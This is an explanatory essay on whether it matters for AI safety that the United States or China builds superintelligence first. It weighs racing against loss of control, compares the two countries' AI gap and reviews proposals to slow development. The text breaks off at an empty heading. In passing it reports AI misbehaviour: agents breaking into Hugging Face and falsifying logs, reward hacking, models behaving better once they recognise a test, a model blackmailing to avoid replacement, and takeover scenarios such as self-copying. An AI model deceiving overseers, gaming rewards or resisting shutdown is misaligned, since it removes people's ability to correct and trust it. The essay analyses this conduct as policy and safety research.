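# Whether it matters for AI safety which country builds superintelligence first

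## What the question asks and what it assumes

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and American politicians often describe the two countries as racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). President Donald Trump said on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

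People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about whether it matters which country builds superintelligence first. Some hold the indifference view, that the risk of humans losing control of a very powerful AI is about the same whichever country builds it first. Others hold the US-first view, that the world is safer if the United States, or a group of democracies, builds it before China does. The disagreement affects policy, especially whether to keep advanced computer chips out of China. Much of it comes from people using the same words to mean different things.

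### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. A superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, would be far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

The word has recently gained a second meaning. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the White House said the two had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". American officials who talk about "SI" therefore often mean AI in general, including systems already on sale. The safety debate uses the word in its older and much stronger sense.

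Misalignment is an AI's pursuit of goals other than those its developers or users intended. Something similar happens in any call centre where the manager wants customers helped but pays staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour, because calls are easy to count. The staff bear the customers no ill will, but they soon hang up on anyone with a complicated problem because long calls reduce their pay.

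Developers train AI systems with rewards that stand in for what they want, and Rendall and colleagues point out that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Developers can see what a system does during training, but they mostly do not know why, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour. A system that behaved well in training may therefore behave differently once deployed. The most advanced systems can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response, which makes testing less useful.

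Milder forms of the problem have already appeared. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

Loss of control means that no human group can correct or stop a misaligned AI. This could happen without the AI hating humans. Stephen Hawking compared such an AI to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. People also couldn't count on switching the system off. Being off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal it had, so it might copy itself across the internet or persuade someone to leave it running. How likely any of this is remains disputed. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely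 confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

A controlled superintelligence does what some person, company or government wants, whether or not those wants are good. One that helped a dictator find and jail every opponent would still count as controlled.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The holder might be a government, a company, or, if humans lose control of the AI, the AI itself.

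Chip denial means preventing China from buying, renting or making advanced AI chips, mainly through export controls. Developers need enormous numbers of these chips to train and run their models. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China since 2022.

### Two questions inside one sentence

The claim that "the world is safer if America is first" combines the question of how likely loss of control is with the question of how good or bad the result would be if somebody kept control. Laying out the four possible outcomes separates the two questions.

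| | Somebody keeps control | Nobody keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| **United States first** | A person, company or government in the United States directs the superintelligence | The superintelligence pursues its own goals and no human group can stop it |
| **China first** | A person, company or government in China directs the superintelligence | The superintelligence pursues its own goals and no human group can stop it |

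The indifference view is about the right-hand column, whose two cells describe the same outcome. People who hold this view think that outcome is about equally likely in either row. The US-first view is mainly about the left-hand column, where its supporters prefer the top cell to the bottom one. Some of them also believe that American developers are less likely to lose control. That claim needs separate evidence because it depends on how companies test and restrain their systems, whereas the preference for an American winner depends on how governments and companies behave when they have power over others.

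One person can hold both views. Let *p* be the chance that whoever is first loses control, and suppose that it is the same for both countries and that losing control is equally bad in either case. Let *A* be the value of a world with an American-controlled superintelligence and *C* the value of a world with a Chinese-controlled one. The expected benefit of an American win is then

(1 − *p*) × (*A* − *C*).

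A tenth of the difference between the winners counts if *p* is 90 per cent, and nine tenths if *p* is 10 per cent. So someone can fully accept the indifference view and still want America to win, unless she thinks *p* is close to 1 or that *A* and *C* are about equally good. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, takes roughly this position. It expresses worry about hostile superintelligence and supports regulation to guard against it, but also favours keeping the United States ahead, citing "a natural reluctance to let it fall into the hands of dictators".

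The formula treats *p* as fixed, but racing may well raise it. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race: falling behind a rival, setting off a war, and losing control of the AI. The table has no cell for war because war could start before anyone builds superintelligence.

### What "first" takes for granted

Asking which country will be first assumes a specific goal to reach. Astral Codex Ten divides the competition into computing power, models and applications, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another. In 2025 the blog estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, equivalent to one to two years of progress, and thought China was most likely to dominate in applications such as manufacturing and weapons. According to the blog, China has adopted a "fast follow" strategy of accepting somewhat weaker models for a decade and putting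 them to work in factories, robots and drones sooner than the Americans do.

If AI improves steadily, that is a sensible plan, and it makes little sense to ask who was first. But if there is a threshold beyond which an AI can rapidly improve itself, a year's head start at that point could outweigh any number of drones. The idea of a finishing point therefore depends heavily on what researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible in the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering. They also cite serious sceptics and accept that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for societies to adapt.

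Even AGI, the nearer milestone, has no agreed marker. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put a 50 per cent chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, while a few writers maintain that AGI is already here. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a thing that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They are right, but their answer doesn't explain how anyone would know that the race was over. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, in which case the two countries may not be pursuing the same goal.

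The question also assumes that building superintelligence first could give a country a decisive strategic advantage. A superintelligence might let its owner cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent by locating every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building a missile defence that nothing gets through. Fearon doubts it could do this, because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to beat. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

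Leads among current AI models are short-lived. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Copying also narrows leads. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one; China's government calls the accusations unfounded. It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to superintelligence. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and a government that kept its system secret and used it immediately would give rivals neither that access nor time to catch up.

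How long a lead lasts matters to both columns of the table. Suppose an American developer builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it but gains no lasting advantage. A Chinese developer could then build another a few months later and lose control of that one.

Finally, talk of a national race assumes that a country will build superintelligence, but companies currently build the models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Rendall and colleagues expect that states seeking influence will eventually back the most powerful systems, in which case the company may matter less. But if an American company builds superintelligence first, that does not by itself give anything to the American government, let alone the American public.

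### How far apart the two countries are

At the end of November 2026, the leading public model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, it scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models that scored in between. The other leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai (also called Zhipu).

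Four months earlier the race had looked much closer. Kimi K3, released in July, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how the result undermined the estimates that had reassured American policymakers, which put China six to twelve months behind.

A lead is a length of time, so estimates in months are the most useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and December 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In spring 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. CAISI placed the model about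 eight months behind the American frontier and said that the gap was widening, whereas DeepSeek had presented it as roughly level with the American models of the day. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap at the time.

Other estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison approximates one between the countries. Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at four months on average in the first part of 2026. On cybersecurity alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months, down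 from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Some of the cyber scores are weakly supported. For example, CAISI based its figure for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Percentages give a different impression. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 described the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3 per cent gap in the autumn on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 points are 28 per cent fewer than Claude Fable 5.2's 65. The percentage depends on the test, and when both models score above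 80 out of 100, few points are left to separate them.

The estimates in months are the better guide, and most of those for 2026 put the Americans four to eight months ahead. Astral Codex Ten derived a longer lead, one to two years, from computing power; copying and rented chips may explain part of the difference. The gap may have grown since then. Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months, because Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips abroad and American developers have improved their defences against distillation. But the nine months are a projection, and the article applies Barry's figure for cybersecurity to capabilities in general. Artificial Analysis also changed its scoring method in the weeks before the November figures. All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and the gap between unreleased models could be smaller or larger.

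The two governments have meanwhile begun to discuss the risks with each other. In September 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, amid fresh friction over American chip restrictions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision an AI makes, and China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

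## The argument that a misaligned superintelligence has no winning country

A country gains from building superintelligence first only if somebody there controls it, and people who hold the indifference view doubt that anybody would. Their versions of the argument differ, but most of them go through the same steps:

1. Developers in the United States and China train AI systems by the same methods.
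2. Those methods do not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intended.
3. Nobody could correct or stop a superintelligence that had other goals.
4. The harm it did would not stop at a border.
5. So the nationality of its developers does not change the outcome.

The last line may mean only that losing control is equally bad whichever country loses it, which follows if nobody can stop a superintelligence and its harm reaches everyone. Or it may mean that the two countries are equally likely to lose control, which is a stronger claim because it assumes that developers who use the same methods run the same risk.

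### A difficulty both countries share

Engineers train a large language model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, little by little until the model scores well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe the result as grown, not crafted. Kraus (2025) explains in a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, that a programmer can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion weights and work out what they will make a model do, much as parents can't tell from their baby's genes how the child will behave.

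Chinese developers work the same way. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre lists DeepSeek's model alongside ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Grok and Claude as products of huge computations on huge amounts of data. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025) describes rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, a technique that American developers also use. Chinese engineers have no clearer view of a model's goals than American ones, because the whole field lacks the necessary knowledge.

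A solution to alignment might spread too. Rendall and colleagues point out that no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each would have a reason to share an alignment method with the other. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a government might hesitate if the research would also help its rival build more capable models.

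### How training can produce the wrong goals

Misalignment starts with the reward used in training, which is only a proxy for what developers want. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, even when developers don't want that behaviour. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and reported that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward.

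Developers could not infer the AI's goal even from a perfect score, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* gives the example of an AI trained to pick strawberries that might instead have learned to pick the nearest red object. Nobody could tell the difference in a strawberry field, but in a vegetable garden the AI would also pick red peppers.

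In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) found something like this in a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained it on examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for and did not know about. The model then began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects and saying that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the wider bad behaviour did not appear. So identical outputs in training produced models with very different characters. The researchers chose unusually bad training material, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong.

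Testing should expose such hidden differences, but only if the model does not recognise the test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to secretly break rules or hide information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 safety report on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, for the same concern.

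These findings are good evidence that training is unreliable, but much weaker evidence that it usually produces goals dangerous to humanity. To support that second claim, Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children, yet produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos. An AI that developers had rewarded for being helpful might likewise end up with strange goals and have little use for humans in pursuing them. Kraus objects that nobody supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, try awkward test cases and change their methods, and their companies have to sell useful products and obey the law. The objection is fair, but weaker if models can recognise the test cases.

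### Why a mistake could be permanent and worldwide

Suppose training goes wrong and produces a superintelligence with goals nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting it to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. It could think thousands of times faster than a person, copy itself in minutes, and use science that humans haven't discovered yet. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop such an AI would come before it became superintelligent. Before that point, humans and the AI might each have a reason to strike first, because humans would fear that the AI was about to gain a decisive advantage and the AI would expect humans to shut it down.

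Kraus is less sure that the AI would win, because intelligence is not the same as power. Cheap, fast models could check everything a more powerful one wrote for signs of plotting. Biological laboratories could tighten their security. Inventing new weapons might still take slow physical experiments, and by then there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of them on the human side. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people who could not align one AI could not align the others either, and that the agents might cooperate against humans. Kraus's defences look most useful against a system only moderately cleverer than people. They also have to be in place beforehand, and one country might have more of them than another.

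It is easier to accept that the harm would cross borders, since an AI could copy itself across the internet. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. It might also harm people unintentionally, like the engineer in Hawking's comparison, by using up resources they need. A weaker AI could cause a disaster in only one country, but some human group would still be able to stop it, so this would not be a loss of control in the sense that matters here.

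### How certain the authors are

Yudkowsky and Soares make the boldest version of the argument. If any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and present understanding, they write, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They do not claim that alignment will always be impossible, but they leave almost no room for a good result under those conditions. Yudkowsky told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the same institute, proposes that all countries halt dangerous advances and keep the safe AI applications they already have.

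Aguirre also thinks that no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence, but he is less definite about whether it would treat people well. Even if it did, he argues, the AI would control the future and the country that built it would have given power away, so his argument against racing doesn't depend on the AI being hostile.

Rendall and colleagues' argument requires only a serious probability of danger, a much weaker claim. They call it uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones, and say that none of their scenarios is a foregone conclusion. But they argue that the possible loss is so large that even someone who thought the danger probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore it. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compared hoping the danger will never arrive to driving towards a cliff and counting on running out of petrol.

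Surveys of AI researchers fit this milder version better than the bold one. In 2022 nearly half of more than 550 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, if anyone built high-level machine intelligence. In a larger survey the following year, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, by 2043. Yudkowsky's near certainty is therefore not the common view among AI researchers, though their opinions about something that doesn't exist yet can't show that he is wrong.

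### Races that nobody wins

Rendall and colleagues only partly accept the view that it doesn't matter which country wins, since the first of the three dangers they see in a race is that the United States might lose it.

The second danger is war. A race would push armies to automate, leaving commanders less time to think in a crisis and perhaps tempting a weaker nuclear power to let an AI decide when to launch. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might believe they would win a fight. A government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might attack before it was too late. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looked harmless, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. A race would also make any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan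 produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Their third danger is losing control of the AI, in which case no country wins. In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by "scaling quickly" and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that supported it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety group at MIT, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that this plan would start a "suicide race". An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but both sides lose a suicide race as soon as either one finishes. Tegmark thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to align or control it. He says most alignment work teaches models not to say bad things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views.

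Tegmark's reply depends on this forecast about control. Amodei accepts that AI smarter than humans could take over, but does not expect his side to lose control of it. Someone who believes a developer could build AGI in a sealed laboratory and test it safely before release has no reason to call the race suicidal. Tegmark challenges such people to publish a plan. He argues that a company with a working plan would want its competitors to have it, since losing to a rival's aligned AGI is better than losing to an AI nobody controls. He concludes that companies claiming to have a secret plan are lying, but they might instead be overconfident, or expect to win and so see no need to share it.

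Katja Grace (2023), in TIME's *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, argues more modestly that people can race even when racing is a bad strategy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the game that supporters of racing have in mind. Two countries get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both held back than if they both raced.

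Suppose that whoever builds AGI first loses control of it. Any outcome in which either side races is then worth about nothing to both, while holding back together is still worth 3. Neither side gains by racing any longer, even if the other races. The real chance of losing control lies somewhere between those assumed in these two games, and Grace lists what the answer depends on, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how bad it is to come second, and how other countries respond.

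Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one man reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. Her later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026), describes cities hauling wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. No one knows whether each horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing other cities pull is a poor reason to pull harder. Her argument requires only enough doubt about what is inside to make the citizens look first.

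### Whether the same methods carry the same risk

Two developers who train models by the same methods may run different risks if one is more careful, has more time, or is more willing to stop, just as two surgeons who use the same technique can lose very different numbers of patients.

How careful the developers are could matter a good deal. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their argument with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developers and takes over the world. Kraus points out that the developers help Sable a great deal by doing no real safety testing and by carrying on even though it has begun to think in a language they can't interpret. A company that stopped at that warning might have avoided the disaster, and such companies may be more common in one country than the other.

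Time matters if researchers can use it to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues say that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, and that a race would leave less time for work on alignment. A country with a long lead could use some of it for safety work, as supporters of an American lead often point out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the other side's best reason to doubt that slowing down helps much, which is that researchers may need more capable models to study or to do some of the research. If so, a few extra months with today's models would do little to improve safety in either country.

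No single country can fully control whether development stops. If several developers could build a superintelligence and they disagree about whether it is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody. A 2020 count found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Competition also puts careful developers at a disadvantage, because whoever skips safety work may finish first. In a close race, the winner would probably have neglected safety whichever country it was in, which would make the two countries' risks more alike. A long lead weakens this effect.

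Many opponents of racing say that a race is dangerous because it makes developers hurry. But if hurry greatly raises the risk, a country whose developers hurry less is a safer place to build superintelligence, and it matters which country is first. Opponents can reply that American and Chinese developers are about equally hasty. That may be true, but showing it requires evidence about companies and governments, not just about their shared training methods. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem because they think no care possible today would be enough, but they then have to defend the claim that disaster is nearly certain.

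### Two claims that need different evidence

People who say it makes no difference which country is first may therefore mean either the strong claim that losing control is nearly certain everywhere or the weak claim that the two countries' risks are similar. Some invented numbers show how the weak claim can be true when the strong one is false.

| Risk if the United States is first | Risk if China is first | Nearly certain everywhere? | Small difference? |
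|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 11% | No | Yes |
| 30% | 60% | No | No |

If losing control is nearly certain whichever country is first, the risk can differ only slightly between countries. But a small difference doesn't imply that losing control is nearly certain. Both risks could be low, and which country wins would then still matter a good deal. Even in the top row, the chance of keeping control is twice as high with the United States first, although it is only 2 per cent.

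Near certainty would require evidence about alignment methods showing that dangerous goals keep appearing however careful the developers are, and that safeguards which work on weaker systems fail on stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the safeguards to fail in this way. They argue that an AI researchers can safely test operates under different conditions from one that could kill everybody, much as a spacecraft's tests on Earth differ from its arrival at Mars. Kraus sees no good reason to expect such a sharp break. If capabilities rise gradually, each generation of AI could help make the next one safer. Alignment methods that kept working through several generations would count against near certainty, though Yudkowsky and Soares could always reply that the dangerous generation had not yet arrived.

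Evidence that the risk of losing control differs little between countries has to come from comparing them. The comparison would cover how developers test and restrain their models, how much time they allow themselves, and whether they or their governments would stop a dangerous project. It would also have to estimate how much these things lower the risk, because a large gap in safety practices hardly matters if the practices don't work. The comparison might not favour the United States. If Chinese developers turned out to be slower and more careful, humans would be more likely to keep control after a Chinese win. Someone who feared Chinese rule would then have to weigh that against what the Chinese government might do with a superintelligence that obeyed it.

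## The argument that the United States should be first

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the United States building superintelligence first, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He took loss of control seriously, and thought the best protection against it was for the United States and its allies to be well ahead of China when superintelligence arrived.

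Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks as Iraq, but its weapons were decades more advanced. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner feared what a dictatorship would do with such a lead. He expected China to compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. He thought a safety treaty was "fanciful" because a government that secretly broke it might be unbeatable within months. He preferred that the United States wait until it was certain to win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in exchange for accepting safety rules.

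### From speeding up to slowing down

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a similar plan, the one Tegmark called a suicide race. He and his colleagues at Anthropic have since put more weight on the dangers. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, told a congressional committee on China that winning was "necessary but not sufficient". He described an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a fictional company's emails, which implied that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In some runs the model tried to blackmail him. Models from the other major developers behaved similarly. Clark said that Americans could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China.

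By January 2026 Amodei was warning of a "real danger" of civilisation-scale damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In May his company, Anthropic, published *2028* (2026), which describes two possible futures. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, they are only a few months ahead, and China makes up the difference by putting AI to work faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic said this competition had no finishing line, whereas Aschenbrenner had thought a few months might settle it. In June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for binding rules like those for aircraft, under which the American government could block a dangerous model. He also wanted a coalition of democracies to stay ahead.

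Amodei's position changed most in September. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By September he wanted developers to slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face. But Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. In a second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 30 November, Amodei asked for a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one.

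Aschenbrenner had suggested that the United States might "cash in" some of its lead at a critical moment, and by late 2026 Amodei thought that moment had come.

### Four claims that people make together

The US-first view usually combines four claims:

- A lead gives developers time to make AI safer.
- American developers are more careful than Chinese ones.
- American institutions can restrain those developers.
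- American control of an aligned superintelligence would be better than Chinese control.

Any of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence. Whether a lead improves safety depends on how long leads last and what the leaders do with them. Supporting the claim about institutions requires cases in which courts, Congress or regulators made a powerful company act against its wishes. Comparing safety practices would test the claim about careful developers. The case for preferring American control depends on how governments treat people in their power.

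In a passage that Bauschard quotes from the September essay, Amodei says he expects Chinese projects to face alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". He fears that if the Chinese projects escaped those risks, China could use its AI to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard accuses him of forgetting about loss of control as soon as he turns to China. That is unfair, since the passage covers both the case where China loses control of its AI and the case where it doesn't. The claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" the risks is weaker, because in the same essay Amodei points to the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

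### How a lead could pay for safety

Suppose the United States is two years ahead when AI systems start rapidly improving themselves. Its developers could move a large share of their chips from making models more capable to alignment research, or they could pause for six months to check that the systems were safe and still be eighteen months ahead. With a lead of only two months, the same pause would leave them four months behind.

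Aschenbrenner considered a tight race the greatest risk because he expected that neither side would stop. Each would fear the other's breakthrough and rush through the most dangerous period without checking anything. Anthropic argues along the same lines, though less dramatically, that when Chinese models are level or close behind, companies feel pressure to release new models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing.

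Amodei has four uses for the extra time, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Developers would fix weaknesses in the monitoring of their models and in the sealed environments where they run them. They would do more research on alignment and on interpretability, which tries to show what is happening inside a model. They would also design tests that a clever model could not evade. He also suggests checkpoints at certain levels of capability, where developers would need evidence that a model had particular safety properties before they could go further.

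Amodei believes that with an extra year or two for this work, developers could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". This judgement may be right, but nobody has measured how much safety an extra month adds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that no present technique would work will think that an extra year changes very little.

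Another problem with the plan is that the American lead is short. Amodei wants one or two extra years, but would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wrote in his November essay that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Using the whole lead would therefore give them a year at best, and would leave the two countries level, in the kind of race that Anthropic wants to avoid. The plan can provide the time Amodei wants only if the lead grows, or if Chinese developers slow down when American ones do.

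Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead to give the United States military superiority, which shrinks with each month that developers spend on safety checks. If a few months could be decisive, as he thought possible, a government would find them very hard to give up.

### Whether leaders slow down

In 2026, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and planned to add more than 100 others, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Freedom Bunker reports that it also paused new general releases of frontier models until it got better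 at detecting misuse.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". Epoch AI found that Chinese models trail by an average of seven months, so the delay used about a fifth of that lead. Because nothing forced the company to wait, the delay is the best evidence so far that a leading developer will give up some of its lead for safety.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Reuters observed that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). In September, Häggström had compared Amodei to a man driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, who proposes slowing to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is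 willing to pace the frontier*). He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI could fully improve itself, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI paused training in 2026, but companies can end such pauses whenever they like. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and earlier that year the company removed its safety framework's pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Whether it pauses next time depends on what its managers think and how close their competitors are.

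Those competitors are mostly American. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stopped for half a year would probably fall behind other American companies long before it fell behind Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If one company pauses and another doesn't, the United States keeps its lead, but the company that didn't pause then has the most capable American model. A lead over China therefore does little for safety unless the American developers slow down together.

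Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

President Trump refused. He argued that the United States could not risk losing its lead over China (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*) and called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy" (Mint, *Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI*). Supporters of the US-first view expect a lead to allow caution, but Trump treated the lead as a reason against it. A longer lead might not change his mind, since the United States could still lose it. Ten weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, but Trump's refusal meant that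 the companies lacked the help they would need to slow down together.

So far, then, leaders have spent weeks. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both had at least several months in mind.

### Whether a lead lasts

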